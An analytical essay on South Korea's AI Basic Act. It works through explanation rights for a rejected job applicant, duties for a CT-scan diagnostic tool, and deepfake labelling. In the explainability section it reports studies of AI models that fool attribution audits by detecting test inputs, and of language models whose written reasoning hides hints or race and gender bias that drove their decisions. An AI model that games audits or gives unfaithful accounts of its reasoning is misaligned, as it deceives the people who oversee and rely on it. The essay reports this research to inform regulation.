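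The National Human Rights Commission largely agrees with these groups, according to Park. In September 2025 it opposed a hasty postponement of the Act's regulatory provisions, and in December it asked MSIT to improve the draft decree on human dignity and other human rights grounds. A month later the ministry's final Guideline still classified employers as users.

Replacing "user" with "affected person", as the Action Plan proposes, would therefore help the applicant but may not be enough. Park would require employers to tell affected persons that they use AI, but would also remove many duties that apply once a system is in use, leaving protection at that stage to the laws of each sector. Under such a reform, the applicant would learn that AI had assessed her, but whether she learned why it rejected her could depend on employment law.

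### The arithmetic of one rejection

Suppose the tool uses this formula:

Score = 0.5 × experience + 0.3 × test + 0.2 × interview

The applicant has 40 for experience, 70 for the test and 50 for the interview. Her score is 20 + 21 + 10 = 51, which is 9 points too low.

We can see what lowered her score by comparing her with an average applicant, who has 65 on everything and so scores 65. Her experience rating is 25 points below average and counts for half of the score, so it lowers her score by 12.5 points. Her test is 5 points above average, which adds 1.5. Her interview subtracts 3. These contributions add up to −14, the difference between her score of 51 and the average of 65.

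Another kind of explanation, which computer scientists call a counterfactual, describes what would have changed the outcome. An experience rating of 58 would have added the missing 9 points. If only her test score had been different, she would have needed a perfect 100, and if only her interview score had been different, she would have needed 95. More experience is therefore the most realistic single change, although 50 for experience and 70 for the interview would also have been enough.

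*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes "outcome-based" from "process-based" explanations. These calculations are outcome-based, while a published plan under the Korean Act contains mainly process-based explanations.

| What she might want to know | In the published plan? | In an individual explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool considers experience, a test and an interview | Yes | Yes |
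| Experience has a weight of 0.5 | Perhaps, unless it is a trade secret | If the company discloses it |
| She received 40, 70 and 50 | No | Yes |
| Her experience cost her 12.5 points | No | Yes |
| A rating of 58 for experience would have passed her | No | Yes |

The individual ratings matter most if the tool has made a mistake. Suppose it misread the dates of her last job and rated her experience 40 instead of 60. With the correct rating, she would have scored 61 and passed. If she can see the 40, she has a reason to ask how the tool counted her years of work.

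Even in this simple case, the contributions depend on the comparison. Suppose the applicants the retailer hired averaged 60 for experience, 80 for the test and 60 for the interview, for a score of 66. Compared with them, she loses 10 points on experience, 3 on the test and 2 on the interview. Her test result, which previously looked like an advantage, now counts against her, though neither her application nor the formula has changed. A company that reports contributions should therefore state whom it compared her with.

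### Neural networks and language models

Many current systems have no such formula. A neural network may calculate the score from hundreds of features, and a language model may read the whole CV and write an assessment. Three common ways to explain their results are to estimate how much each part of the input contributed, to find changes that would alter the result, and to prompt the model for an explanation.

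Estimating how much each fact contributed to a score, known as feature attribution, is difficult when facts matter only in combination. Suppose a network adds 10 points when an applicant has both retail experience and a language certificate, but nothing for either alone. Removing either one lowers the score by 10, so adding the two effects gives 20 points, twice the real bonus. A widely used method based on Shapley values, from game theory, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, and gives each fact 5 points. The total is then correct, but the split is a convention for dividing a joint effect, and nothing inside the network corresponds to 5 points for a certificate.

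A company can also manipulate attribution. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues tested two popular attribution methods, which alter a model's inputs and measure how its output changes. They built a model that discriminated by race on real records but detected the artificial inputs these methods generate and did not discriminate on those. The methods then mostly attributed the model's decisions to harmless features. A regulator who sees only a supplier's attribution charts would have no protection against this.

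Looking inside the model is more direct, but so far incomplete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the approximate size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an employer could not rely on it to explain every rejection.

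Counterfactuals are easier to check because the company can run the system again with a higher experience rating, or two more years of work on the CV, and see whether the result changes. Asking a language model to guess its own counterfactuals works less well. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne and colleagues asked several models for the smallest change to an input that would reverse their prediction. The models often suggested changes too small to reverse it. When not asked to keep the change small, they usually found one that worked but was far larger than necessary. An applicant who relied on such advice might spend a year gaining experience that was not enough, or think she needed five years when one would do.

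A model's own stated reasons are the easiest explanation to produce and to read. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested how far such reasons can be trusted. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In most cases, then, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned what had changed the answer.

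*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes an experiment much closer to the retailer's case. Language models decided which candidates to interview, using CVs that were identical except for names suggesting a different race or gender. With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be highly selective, the models favoured Black over white candidates and female over male candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12%. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had played a part. A rejected candidate who received that reasoning would have read about skills and experience and found no reason to suspect discrimination.

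The evaluation group METR got more encouraging results when it repeated the hint experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When models could use a hint only by working through it in writing, their reasoning almost always showed that they had done so. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to complete the task. But a model can prefer certain names without working anything out, so its stated reasons can easily omit that preference. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates may differ for newer ones, but the results are still a good reason to test a model's explanation before sending it to an applicant.

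### What "technically feasible" can mean

The Act does not define the phrase. For the simple formula, anyone who has the weights and ratings can calculate the entire explanation in a minute, so a company that withholds part of it must have a reason other than feasibility, such as trade secrecy.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a neural network arrived at a score. But the company can normally report the facts it entered, the result and the cutoff, and it can rerun the application with changes. Language models may give different answers to the same input, so the company may need to repeat each test. If the applicant's CV passes in 8 of 100 runs, and a version with two more years of experience passes in 70, then experience matters. The result also depends partly on chance, and the applicant might have a separate complaint about that.

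The most sensible reading is therefore that feasibility limits how complete and certain an explanation must be, but rarely justifies giving none. It also seems reasonable to expect a company to distinguish a tested counterfactual from a model's own explanation of its decision, because the experiments show that such explanations can be wrong about what affected the decision.

It is harder to decide whether feasibility should be judged by the model a company has chosen or by the models it could have chosen. Article 34 can be read to count only the chosen model. A company would then owe less explanation the more opaque its technology is. If it could have used the simple formula with nearly the same accuracy, it would gain a legal advantage by using a neural network instead. This reading would weaken the duty for exactly the systems that applicants find hardest to contest. BSA, a trade association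 whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the Korean government in 2021 for explainability requirements that depend on risk and context, as Park reports. Such requirements could be stricter for a tool that rejects people automatically than for one that only sorts applications by date.

Many companies will also build their hiring tools on someone else's general-purpose model. They cannot inspect the model, but they can rerun it with altered job applications. Park criticizes the Guidelines for leaving open whether the high-impact duties extend to the model's developer, and the Action Plan calls for MSIT to exclude general-purpose models explicitly. The company that built the hiring tool would then have to do the testing itself, which is fair, since it knows what the tool is for.

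### Rights under the data protection and credit laws

The applicant's best route to an explanation is probably Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people the right to refuse a fully automated decision and to demand an explanation of it. In the translation that Chambers quotes, people file their objection with the "personal information controller", the organization responsible for the data. Here that is the retailer, which is exempt under MSIT's reading of the AI Basic Act.

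Her right to refuse the decision does not apply if the retailer relied on her consent, on a law or on the needs of a contract, and online application forms usually ask for consent. She can still demand an explanation. The decree that accompanies this law requires the explanation to cover the result, the main types of personal data used, how they influenced the decision, and the procedure. That would include the 51 points and the weight given to her work history. It might not include the rating of 58 that would have passed her.

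Guidance from the Personal Information Protection Commission limits this right. It treats a rejection based solely on an AI interview as automated, but not one where a hiring committee makes the actual decision and only consults the AI's output. If the retailer has a manager properly review each application, the applicant loses her right under Article 37-2. She may also lose the protection of the AI Basic Act, since human involvement counts against high-impact status. Many people would prefer a human decision, but the AI's score may still have heavily influenced it, and nobody has to tell her how.

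Borrowers have had stronger rights since 2020. Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act lets people ask a lender or credit bureau whether it evaluated them automatically. If it did, they can obtain the result, the main criteria and an overview of the underlying information. They can also submit information in their favour, have errors corrected and request a new calculation. If the system misread a loan applicant's employment dates, the applicant could have them corrected and request a new score. The AI Basic Act gives the rejected job applicant no equivalent right.

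| Provision | Who explains | Who receives the explanation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act, Article 3(2) | Not specified | Affected person | Main criteria and principles |
| AI Basic Act, Article 34 | Developer and deployer | The employer, on MSIT's reading | Results as far as feasible, main criteria, overview of training data |
| Personal Information Protection Act, Article 37-2 | The employer | The applicant | Result, data used and its influence, procedure; only for fully automated decisions |
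| Credit Information Act, Article 36-2 | Lender or credit bureau | The borrower | Result, main criteria, overview of underlying information; also correction and recalculation |

The AI Basic Act and the data protection law can complement each other. The software company explains its tool to the retailer under Article 34 of the first, and the retailer uses that material to explain the rejection to the applicant under Article 37-2 of the second. On this reading, MSIT's decision to treat employers as users does less damage than Park suggests, at least when hiring is fully automated. But this works only if the software company gives the retailer enough information.

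### Informing companies instead of the public

The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI) has asked MSIT to abolish the duty to publish. According to 박, FKI argues that much of the material is core technical information, so companies can disclose very little of it. Deployers also struggle to get the information they need because developers only have to make an effort to supply it. FKI wants developers to be required to give deployers their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection.

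The handover duty is a good idea because a reseller cannot run an explanation plan without the developer's help, and a retailer cannot meet an applicant's request if it has only a product brochure. However, a duty to inform deployers would leave out the retailer as long as MSIT classifies it as a user. For the applicant to benefit, developers or resellers would also have to inform the companies that use the tool to make decisions.

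Park raises an objection that would apply here too. The Guideline already expects developers to contact deployers with certain information. This is hard for a developer that has released its model for anyone to download, because it does not know who has built a hiring tool on it. A practical rule could let such developers publish the information alongside the model, which would bring back publication for at least one group.

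The case for abolishing publication is weaker. The published page shows how to request an explanation and whom to contact, and journalists, researchers and civic groups can compare different suppliers' pages, although FKI is right that a page stripped of trade secrets contains little about the model. Companies could give deployers the confidential details and continue to publish the rest. Neither duty makes the other unnecessary, so FKI's proposed exchange would mainly remove the only part of Article 34 that a rejected applicant can currently use without anyone's permission.

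### Bills for a direct right

Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* summarizes an earlier bill on AI liability that would have created a direct right to request explanations and a right to raise objections in connection with high-risk AI, along with a committee to mediate disputes. But the bill gave these rights to "users", which on a definition like MSIT's would have included the retailer but not the applicant.

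The broadcasting and communications regulator plans a separate law to protect users of AI services, which could repeat this problem. The law would guarantee rights to refuse AI and to request an explanation, and cover AI services provided over communications networks (박준호, 2026, *방미통위 'AI 이용자보호법' 제정 추진*). The outline presented on 30 November concentrates on chatbots and AI agents (서효빈, 2026, *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*). Its drafters want the law to take priority over the AI Basic Act in protecting users, with adjustments where a company has already taken equivalent measures. Whether the law helps job applicants will depend on whether "user" includes someone who had to record an interview for a retailer's software.

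Twelve lawmakers, including Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party, proposed a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a review of AI judgments in public services, according to 김미정 (2026), in *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*. The bill could fill a gap, because Article 37-2 of the data protection law excludes fully automated decisions that administrative authorities make under the general law on public administration. Someone denied a benefit by an automated system could then ask why and have the decision reviewed. A woman rejected for a job by a private retailer would still have to rely on the data protection law.

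## The other high-impact duties, shown on a diagnostic device in a hospital

A company builds software that checks CT scans of emergency patients for bleeding in the brain. It sends suspicious scans to a doctor and reports the rest as normal without a doctor seeing them. A distributor sells the software to a hospital. A 74-year-old woman comes in after a fall, the software misses a small bleed, and the hospital sends her home.

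Under MSIT's reading, the company is the developer, the distributor is a deployer, the hospital is a user and the woman is an affected person. The developer and the distributor therefore have the remaining Article 34 duties of risk management, user protection, human supervision and documentation, but the hospital does not.

The duties apply only if the software is high-impact. According to Park, the only medical devices MSIT's Guideline covers are those in class 4, the highest risk class. It also covers health services in which medical staff cannot actively intervene, which fits software that clears scans by itself. A product that only moves suspicious scans to the top of a doctor's list would probably be outside both groups. Article 2 has no such limits, so a court could still treat the simpler product as high-impact if a delay might lead to a patient's death. MSIT said in January 2026 that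 few systems apart from highly automated cars met its criteria, and that the rules were aimed at future risks.

### What the developer and the distributor must do

The binding rules are short. Besides taking the measures, both companies must post the main points of their risk management plan, explanation plan and user protection measures, as Shin & Kim explain. Most of the practical detail is in MSIT's draft Notice, which the ministry still does not seem to have adopted, and in the Guideline that expands on it.

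Park's overview of the Guideline lists 19 items on these four duties, and 17 of them apply to both developers and deployers. The right-hand column below shows what they could mean for the scan software.

| Duty | What the Guideline lists | Example for the scan software |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify, evaluate and handle risks; set up a responsible team; share information | Estimate how often it misses small bleeds and tell the hospital about known weaknesses |
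| User protection | Manage data, test the system, monitor it in use, collect feedback | Test it on several makes of scanner and watch for errors when a hospital buys a new one |
| Human supervision | Decide when and how people step in; inspect regularly; train staff | Let staff switch off automatic reporting and have a doctor recheck a sample of cleared scans |
| Documentation | Record the measures taken | Keep the test results, risk decisions and training records for five years |

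Park criticizes these items for describing the same general procedures for every kind of high-impact AI. In Park's view, the form of human supervision, for example, should depend on what the AI affects. A person can approve each decision ("human in the loop") or watch the system and interrupt it when necessary ("human on the loop"). Park prefers approval of each decision where AI affects rights, as in hiring, and would make the company that takes the decision responsible for it. Where AI affects safety, Park prefers watching and interrupting, and would assign this to developers so that they can act in an emergency.

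Both the developer and the hospital need to supervise the scan software. The developer can disable a faulty version in every hospital at once, but only someone at the bedside will notice that a patient whose scan the software marked "normal" can no longer move her arm.

User protection fits this case badly because the user is the hospital. One item in the Guideline calls for efforts to compensate users after an incident, which would help the hospital but not the woman whose bleed the software missed. Park considers this excessive, since the hospital can already claim under its contract. The Guideline does ask companies to try to assess whether affected persons' rights are protected, and recommends gathering their opinions every three or six months, which the developer could do here by consulting patient groups. Park objects that the Act provides no basis for these requests, even if they are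 sensible.

### When the developer has already done the work

The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted to avoid making two companies do the same work. It says that under the draft decree, a deployer has met its Article 34 duties if the developer has already fulfilled them. CCIA's summary adds that the deployer must not significantly change what the system does. A distributor that installs the scan software as delivered would meet this condition.

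Suppose the distributor instead makes the software more sensitive at the hospital's request. Out of 1,000 scans, 20 show bleeding. At the original setting, the software catches 18 of these and wrongly flags 49 others. At the new setting, it catches 19 but wrongly flags 196, so doctors have to review 215 scans instead of 67. The software still does the same job, but doctors tired by the extra reviews may dismiss real alarms. It is unclear from the draft's wording whether this is a significant change.

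It is also unclear how much the developer must have done for the deployer to benefit. In CCIA's marked-up version of the draft, the developer must have taken "all or some" of the measures on risk management, explanation and user protection. Read literally, this means that a developer that had only written a risk management plan would free the distributor from everything, including human supervision. It makes more sense to free the distributor only from the work that the developer has done.

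The distributor will need proof in any case. In Lee Geun-woo's view, a duty that another company has fulfilled counts only if the buyer can prove it. The developer only has to make an effort to supply documents, so Lee advises companies that buy AI to secure a contractual right to the developer's assessment and supporting records.

### When the law on medical devices already requires it

Article 34(3) also allows equivalent measures in place of those the article requires. The decree applies this to digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships. Park reports that companies that comply with the law for their sector are exempt from all or part of the Article 34 duties.

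The relevant law for the scan software is the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since 24 January 2025. According to Shin & Kim, it set up approval and safety management for medical products that use technologies such as AI and robotics. The official translation (Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, 2024) has articles on permission to manufacture, approval of clinical study plans and permission for later changes. The government's draft rules under the Act, *디지털의료제품법 시행규칙안*, classify devices by purpose and potential harm, and require a quality management system with security guidelines and a qualified quality manager. The ministry revised its guideline on approving AI devices in May 2025 (Shin & Kim, *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정*, 2025).

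Much of this overlaps with Article 34. A developer that has studied its software's failures as part of getting it approved should not have to write a second risk management plan for MSIT. The overlap is less obvious for human supervision, because a quality manager mainly supervises how the company makes the device, not how a hospital uses it.

The exemption probably covers the distributor too, because otherwise the law would require more of the distributor than of the company that built the software. One could still argue that the distributor cannot rely on the developer's work, since the developer has complied with the device law and not with Article 34 itself.

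Other parts of the AI Basic Act apply even with a full exemption from Article 34. The developer must check whether its software is high-impact, the hospital should receive notice that the product runs on AI, and Article 35 calls for an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. The lawyer Seohyung Lee (2026), in *Strategic inflection point for healthcare companies*, similarly urges health companies to look beyond licensing compliance.

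The AI Basic Act adds the most work for developers when hospital software is not a medical device. A program that allocates intensive-care beds could fall under the health care area in Article 2, yet it may not need approval as a device because it doesn't diagnose or treat anyone. If staff cannot actively intervene in its decisions, its developer would have to take the Article 34 measures without having done similar work for a device regulator.

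The government wants sector laws to fit the AI Basic Act more closely. Ha Jung-woo, vice-chair of the presidential council, said on 6 November that ministries would get a common direction, centred on the Act, for writing or amending their own laws (조벼리, 2026, *하정우 부위원장 "AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화"*).

### Impact assessment

Under Article 35, operators need only make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights before they offer a high-impact product or service. Park notes that MSIT cannot order a correction or impose a fine if they do not. The Guideline assigns the task to deployers, which here means the distributor. The developer would also be a deployer if it sold directly to hospitals. A company can do the assessment itself or commission someone else to do it.

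The draft decree lists seven items that an assessment must cover. For the scan software, they might look like this:

| Item | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Who may be affected | Emergency patients, especially those whose earlier injuries make scans harder to read |
| Which rights are at stake | Life, health and equality |
| What the effects are and how far they reach | Death or disability after a missed bleed, and the cost of long-term care |
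| How people use the AI | It clears normal scans without a doctor, including at night |
| Indicators and how to calculate results | The share of bleeds missed in each age group, confirmed by later scans |
| Preventing risks and making good losses | A second scan for anyone who gets worse, and a compensation policy |
| Results and plan for improvements | Send older patients' scans to a doctor until the next version is ready |

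The result of an assessment can depend on the choice of indicator. Suppose the software misses 4 of 200 bleeds in patients under 70 and 12 of 200 in older patients. The overall miss rate is 4 per cent, but the rate for older patients is 6 per cent, three times the 2 per cent for younger ones. The rule that assessments must take account of people who have difficulty using AI fits this case poorly, because the older patients do not use the software. The item on equality should still reveal the difference.

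The distributor will struggle most with the item on how people use the AI, since it may not know whether a doctor is on duty at night. Park says deployers in this position have to imagine possible uses and conduct "imaginary assessments". Park would give the task to the organizations that use AI, starting with public bodies. A separate law on AI in public administration will require such bodies to conduct impact assessments from 28 February 2027. CCIA wants deployers to lead the assessments and developers to make reasonable efforts to supply technical information. It also wants companies to be allowed to reuse equivalent assessments made under international standards.

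Companies have a commercial reason to get their products assessed. Article 35(2) requires public bodies that intend to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have undergone an assessment. A public hospital choosing between two similar scan readers should consider the assessed one first, though it does not have to buy it. A private hospital can ignore the assessment. MSIT also planned to help companies with the cost.

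Oddly, the preference in Article 35(2) covers only high-impact AI. If the simpler product that sorts a doctor's list is not high-impact, its maker could assess it just as carefully and gain nothing under that article. A more general preference may help that maker. Since 21 July 2026, amended rules have provided for public bodies to give priority to reviewing AI products and services (이데일리, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년*).

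### Dividing the work

Park mainly objects that MSIT has given developers duties that depend on how others use their products. Under the Guideline, developers should monitor the system in use, inspect it regularly, collect feedback and provide training, though a developer that sells through a distributor may never deal with the hospital directly. Park's reform would drop most duties at the stage of use, but developers would still have to build in the functions that make human oversight possible where safety is critical.

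The objection is weaker for the scan software than for a hiring tool. Suppose that 40 hospitals each let the software clear 10,000 scans a year, and that 1 in 1,000 of these contains a bleed. Each hospital then misses 10 bleeds a year. If a doctor rechecks 5 per cent of cleared scans, the hospital will find on average one missed bleed every two years, too few to reveal a pattern. The developer could see about 20 a year from all 40 hospitals, and might notice that most came from one make of scanner. The developer should therefore do some of the monitoring, but this works only if hospitals report what they find, which Article 34 does not require.

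Park also thinks the Guideline requires too much of distributors, which include start-ups with few resources. The rule that lets a distributor rely on the developer's work addresses much of this criticism, at least for a distributor that changes nothing. But if the supplier has neglected its duties, the distributor would have to assess and monitor software that it may be unable to inspect.

CCIA wants deployers to be mainly responsible for risk management, publication and impact assessment, because they decide where and how to use the AI. In this case, however, the hospital makes those decisions, while MSIT counts the distributor as the deployer. On its own, CCIA's proposal would shift the work to the distributor, which knows less about the software than the developer and less about the patients than the hospital. The proposal makes sense only together with CCIA's narrower definition of "user",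 which could make the hospital a deployer.

CCIA also wants to abolish or greatly reduce the duty to publish risk management measures, and to let regulators inspect them in confidence. If companies must still publish some measures, CCIA would let them withhold security details and other sensitive information as well as trade secrets. Withholding security details is reasonable for software connected to a hospital's network, but patients would still need to know whom to contact.

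According to 박, FKI objects to developers and deployers both having duties of notice, labelling and risk management, and wants to divide these duties by role. It proposes that whoever changes an AI system's purpose should manage the risk. If a hospital's doctors uploaded scans to an office chatbot themselves, it is unclear whether the hospital would have to manage the risk, because it would have changed the chatbot's purpose but would still be a user.

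The opposite danger is that dividing the duties leaves nobody responsible. If the law moved risk management from developers to deployers without redefining either, the developer could leave the work to the distributor, which has little influence over treatment. The hospital would still have no duties under Article 34. Medical law and the hospital's liability for negligence would still protect patients, so the gap is smaller than in hiring. But *Digital Healthcare 2025* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains unresolved whether the physician, the developer or the provider is responsible when an inaccurate or biased AI result harms a patient.

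Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, told the November policy forum that the Act doesn't adequately address how to divide responsibility or handle compensation. 김 reports that Jeong wants companies to keep records from which investigators can reconstruct an accident. For the woman sent home, these records would have to show which version of the software read her scan and at what setting. Article 34 requires companies to keep records of their safety measures, but these need not include the version or the setting. Jeong also asks who should be responsible for a model that was sound when the developer supplied it but became defective through a later update. But Jeong wants lawmakers to assess the likely effects of new rules before adding them.

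A working group began turning reform proposals into draft provisions in September (이나연, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*). The government's revision of its high-impact Guideline is also meant to clarify risk management and user protection, according to 서울신문. In its AI Action Plan, the presidential council asks MSIT to ease deployers' duties at the stage of use and to clarify how far developers are responsible for what happens after a sale. Neither request would by itself impose any duties on hospitals.

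One pending bill might do so for public hospitals. In July, Chae Hyun-il and other lawmakers proposed requiring public institutions that use AI to review its security in advance, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data, as 안 reports. These duties would protect the woman's medical records, but they would not require the hospital to check whether the software misses bleeds.

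## Notice and labelling, shown on an AI-generated video

A small studio subscribes to an online video generator. It types in a description and receives a 20-second clip of a reporter standing in a flooded street in Busan. Neither the reporter nor the flood is real, but most people would not notice. The studio downloads the clip and posts it on a video platform, where a viewer copies and reposts it.

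Article 31 gives operators three duties. Under paragraph 1, they must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI. Under paragraph 2, they must indicate that generative AI produced the output. Under paragraph 3, they must add a notice or label that users can clearly recognize to sounds, images and videos that are hard to distinguish from real ones. Lawyers call this content "deepfakes", although the wording doesn't require a real person to appear in it.

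Park considers paragraphs 2 and 3 largely redundant and attributes the overlap to a drafting error. The flood clip falls under both because generative AI made it and it looks real. The main practical difference is that paragraph 3 gives the provider fewer ways to comply.

### Who has to label the clip

All three duties fall on the company that runs the generator. Eichen explains that if the company's website uses another company's model, the Guideline places these duties only on the company that runs the website. The Act is less clear because it refers only to the "AI business operator", which includes developers. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026) uses the example of software that makes actors look younger, and says that both its developer and the company that offers it to film-makers must comply. A foreign generator is also covered if it serves users in Korea.

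| | Advance notice | Mark on output | Clear disclosure of realistic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running the generator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate developer of the model | Not under the Guideline | Not under the Guideline | Not under the Guideline |
| Studio | No | No | No |
| Video platform | No | No | No |
| Viewer who reposts the clip | No | No | No |

The studio has no duties because it is a user. Shin & Kim's examples of users include a YouTuber who makes videos with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and a film producer who adds AI-generated effects. The studio would still have no duties if it sold the clip to a broadcaster, because MSIT's Guideline does not treat a company as a deployer just for supplying AI output as its own product. But if the studio created a virtual singer that fans could chat with, it would be offering an AI service and would have to comply.

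Park objects that end users make most deepfakes but the Act does not cover them. The Act also requires the provider to inform the studio, which already knows that the flood is fake, rather than the viewers, who need to know. MSIT partly corrected this in its Guideline by requiring a mark on the file itself once it leaves the generator, so that the mark can reach viewers too.

However, the Act does not require anyone to keep the mark there. If the studio cuts off the logo before posting, Shin & Kim see no legal basis in current rules for penalizing it, because only operators have duties. Advertising may face a further rule. Shin & Kim report that in April 2026 the Fair Trade Commission, which regulates unfair advertising, proposed requiring advertisements to identify AI-generated people who recommend a product. The proposal responded to advertisements in which artificial "doctors" and "professors"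 promoted health foods and cosmetics. It would apply if the studio had its reporter recommend a brand of rubber boots, but not to the flood clip alone.

### How to give notice

The advance notice can appear in the terms of use, a contract or a manual, or on the packaging or the service's screen. A business that offers AI on its premises can put up a sign. Park doubts whether such general disclosure always satisfies the Act, which requires notice "in advance". A notice in terms the studio accepted a year ago technically comes before the clip, but the studio may never have read it. MSIT can fine an operator for omitting the notice, whereas a missing label leads to a corrective order.

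The labelling rules depend on where people see the output. While the clip stays inside the generator, a logo or message in the interface is enough. Games can identify an AI character in its name or first line of dialogue, and a voice assistant can give a spoken notice before use. When someone downloads or shares the output, the provider must mark the output itself, even if the interface already discloses the use of AI.

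For ordinary output, the decree then lets the provider use either a mark that people can perceive, such as a logo, or one that only software can read, such as metadata. A provider that chooses the second must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI generated the output. Park reports that the chairperson of the National Assembly's science and ICT committee had MSIT add this requirement. Park sees little reason to require such a notice for people who know they are using AI.

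Suppose the studio had made a cartoon of the flood instead. The provider could put a hidden mark in the file and show a message when the studio clicks "download". This would comply, but viewers on the video platform would never see the message. They would learn that AI made the cartoon only if the platform could read the mark and chose to tell them.

Realistic output needs a label that people can perceive, so a hidden mark alone isn't enough.

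| Output | What the Guideline accepts |
|---|---|
| Any clip watched inside the generator | A logo or message in the interface |
| Downloaded cartoon | A visible logo, a message at the start, or a hidden mark with a notice at download |
| Downloaded realistic video | A visible label throughout, such as a logo |
| Realistic video in an artistic work | A notice before or after the work, or one that viewers do not see on screen |
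| Downloaded audio | A short spoken notice at the start; a hidden mark with a notice is also possible if the audio is not realistic |

For realistic output, the decree also requires the provider to consider its main users' age, physical condition and social circumstances. For example, an app for blind users would need a spoken notice, and a generator for children might use a large label in simple words. But the main users of a professional video generator are studios. If "users" has the meaning MSIT gives it elsewhere, the provider could comply with a label that suits a 35-year-old editor, even though many of the people who see the flood clip may be much older.

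### Exceptions

The provider doesn't have to give notice or add a label where the use of AI is obvious, for example from the name of the service, text on the screen or the output itself. If the studio signed up to a service called "AI Video Maker", it would already know that it was using AI. But viewers can't rely on that name once the clip has been downloaded, and the Guideline's rule on exported files suggests that the provider must still mark the clip.

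A second exception covers AI that an operator uses only for its own internal work. If the operator's staff generate a clip for a training session, they don't have to label it. The exception would probably not apply if they published the clip, because the use would no longer be purely internal. The minister can add other exceptions by Notice.

The exception for artistic and creative works is narrower, because the provider must still disclose the use of AI but can do so in a different way. If showing a logo throughout a flood scene would spoil it, the film could show the notice in the credits instead.

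This exception is difficult to apply because the provider has the duty but the studio decides what the clip is for. When the clip is downloaded, the provider cannot tell whether the flood will appear in a feature film or a false news report. It could ask, but people planning to deceive viewers would choose "film". The provider's safest course is to put a logo on every realistic clip, but then film-makers would get almost no benefit from the exception. If it instead removes the logo for anyone who claims to be an artist, the duty would do little to protect viewers.

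In *AI기본법 '표시의무', 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper published by the Korean organization Startup Alliance, 정주연 (2026) sees a similar problem with the other exceptions. Companies can find few examples of when AI use is "obvious", so they label more than they need to. 정주연 also asks who should label output when a company supplies an AI service to a city that offers it to residents.

### What counts as generative AI

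The Act defines generative AI as AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data. In Chambers' translation, the listed outputs start with text and end with "other various outputs". The business federation FKI fears that this wording covers systems that produce scores or probabilities. A shop that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription might then have to give notice and label every prediction. According to 박, FKI wants to limit the definition to AI whose purpose is to create text, pictures, videos and similar content.

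Most of the wording suggests that producing a prediction is not enough to make a system generative AI, though the phrase "other various outputs" gives FKI some support, since a probability is an output. In CSET's translation, predictions are already among the results that define an "AI system", so the narrower definition of generative AI would add almost nothing if it covered every system that produced one. The items before "other various outputs" (text, sound, images and videos) are all kinds of content, which suggests that the phrase refers to further kinds, such as computer code or 3D models.

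The reference to imitation also matters. The flood clip imitates the lighting, movement and sound of real news footage. A bank's model that takes in someone's income and debts and produces "4% risk of default" has learned how those facts relate to risk, but its output doesn't resemble a loan application. FKI's argument is stronger for forecasts, because a model that takes in hourly electricity demand for the past year and produces 24 figures for tomorrow generates something with the same structure as its input. Even so, it seems unlikely that legislators wanted power companies to label their demand forecasts.

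The labelling rule is hard to apply to language models. Suppose a retailer's tool asks one to read a CV and answer with a number from 0 to 100. The model is plainly generative and "51" is text it generated, so the rule as worded probably requires a label. The same score from a simple formula would not need one, although it has the same effect on the applicant. If the tool is high-impact, the retailer should receive advance notice in both cases, so only the labelling differs. FKI's proposal would remove that difference if purpose is judged by the finished tool rather than the model inside it.

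정주연 raises the same question about software that converts information from one form to another, such as speech recognition, machine translation and programs that read text aloud. These systems produce text or sound, and the Act does not require the content to be new. A synthetic voice that reads a novel to a blind listener imitates human speech, so it probably meets the definition. 정주연 compares this with the far more dangerous case of a voice that makes a real person seem to say something they never said. 정주연 also notes that discussions on international standards tend to limit generative AI to systems that create new content. A shopping site's recommendations are an easier case, because they only change the order of existing items.

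### How marks work and how people remove them

A visible logo is part of the picture, so viewers need no special software to see it. Metadata is a record stored in the file alongside the picture. The best-known format comes from C2PA, an industry coalition, and can record which program created a clip and how people later edited it. A hidden watermark changes the picture by amounts too small to see.

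As a simplified example of how a detector finds such small changes, suppose an image has one million pixels, and the generator raises or lowers each one's brightness by 1 according to a secret pattern. The detector takes each pixel's difference from the average brightness, reverses the sign for pixels the pattern darkened, and averages the results. The average is close to 1 if the image has the watermark and close to 0 if it doesn't. If brightness normally varies by about 50 and the pixels are independent, the typical random error is 50 ÷ √1,000,000 = 0.05, so a result of 1 is very unlikely to be chance.

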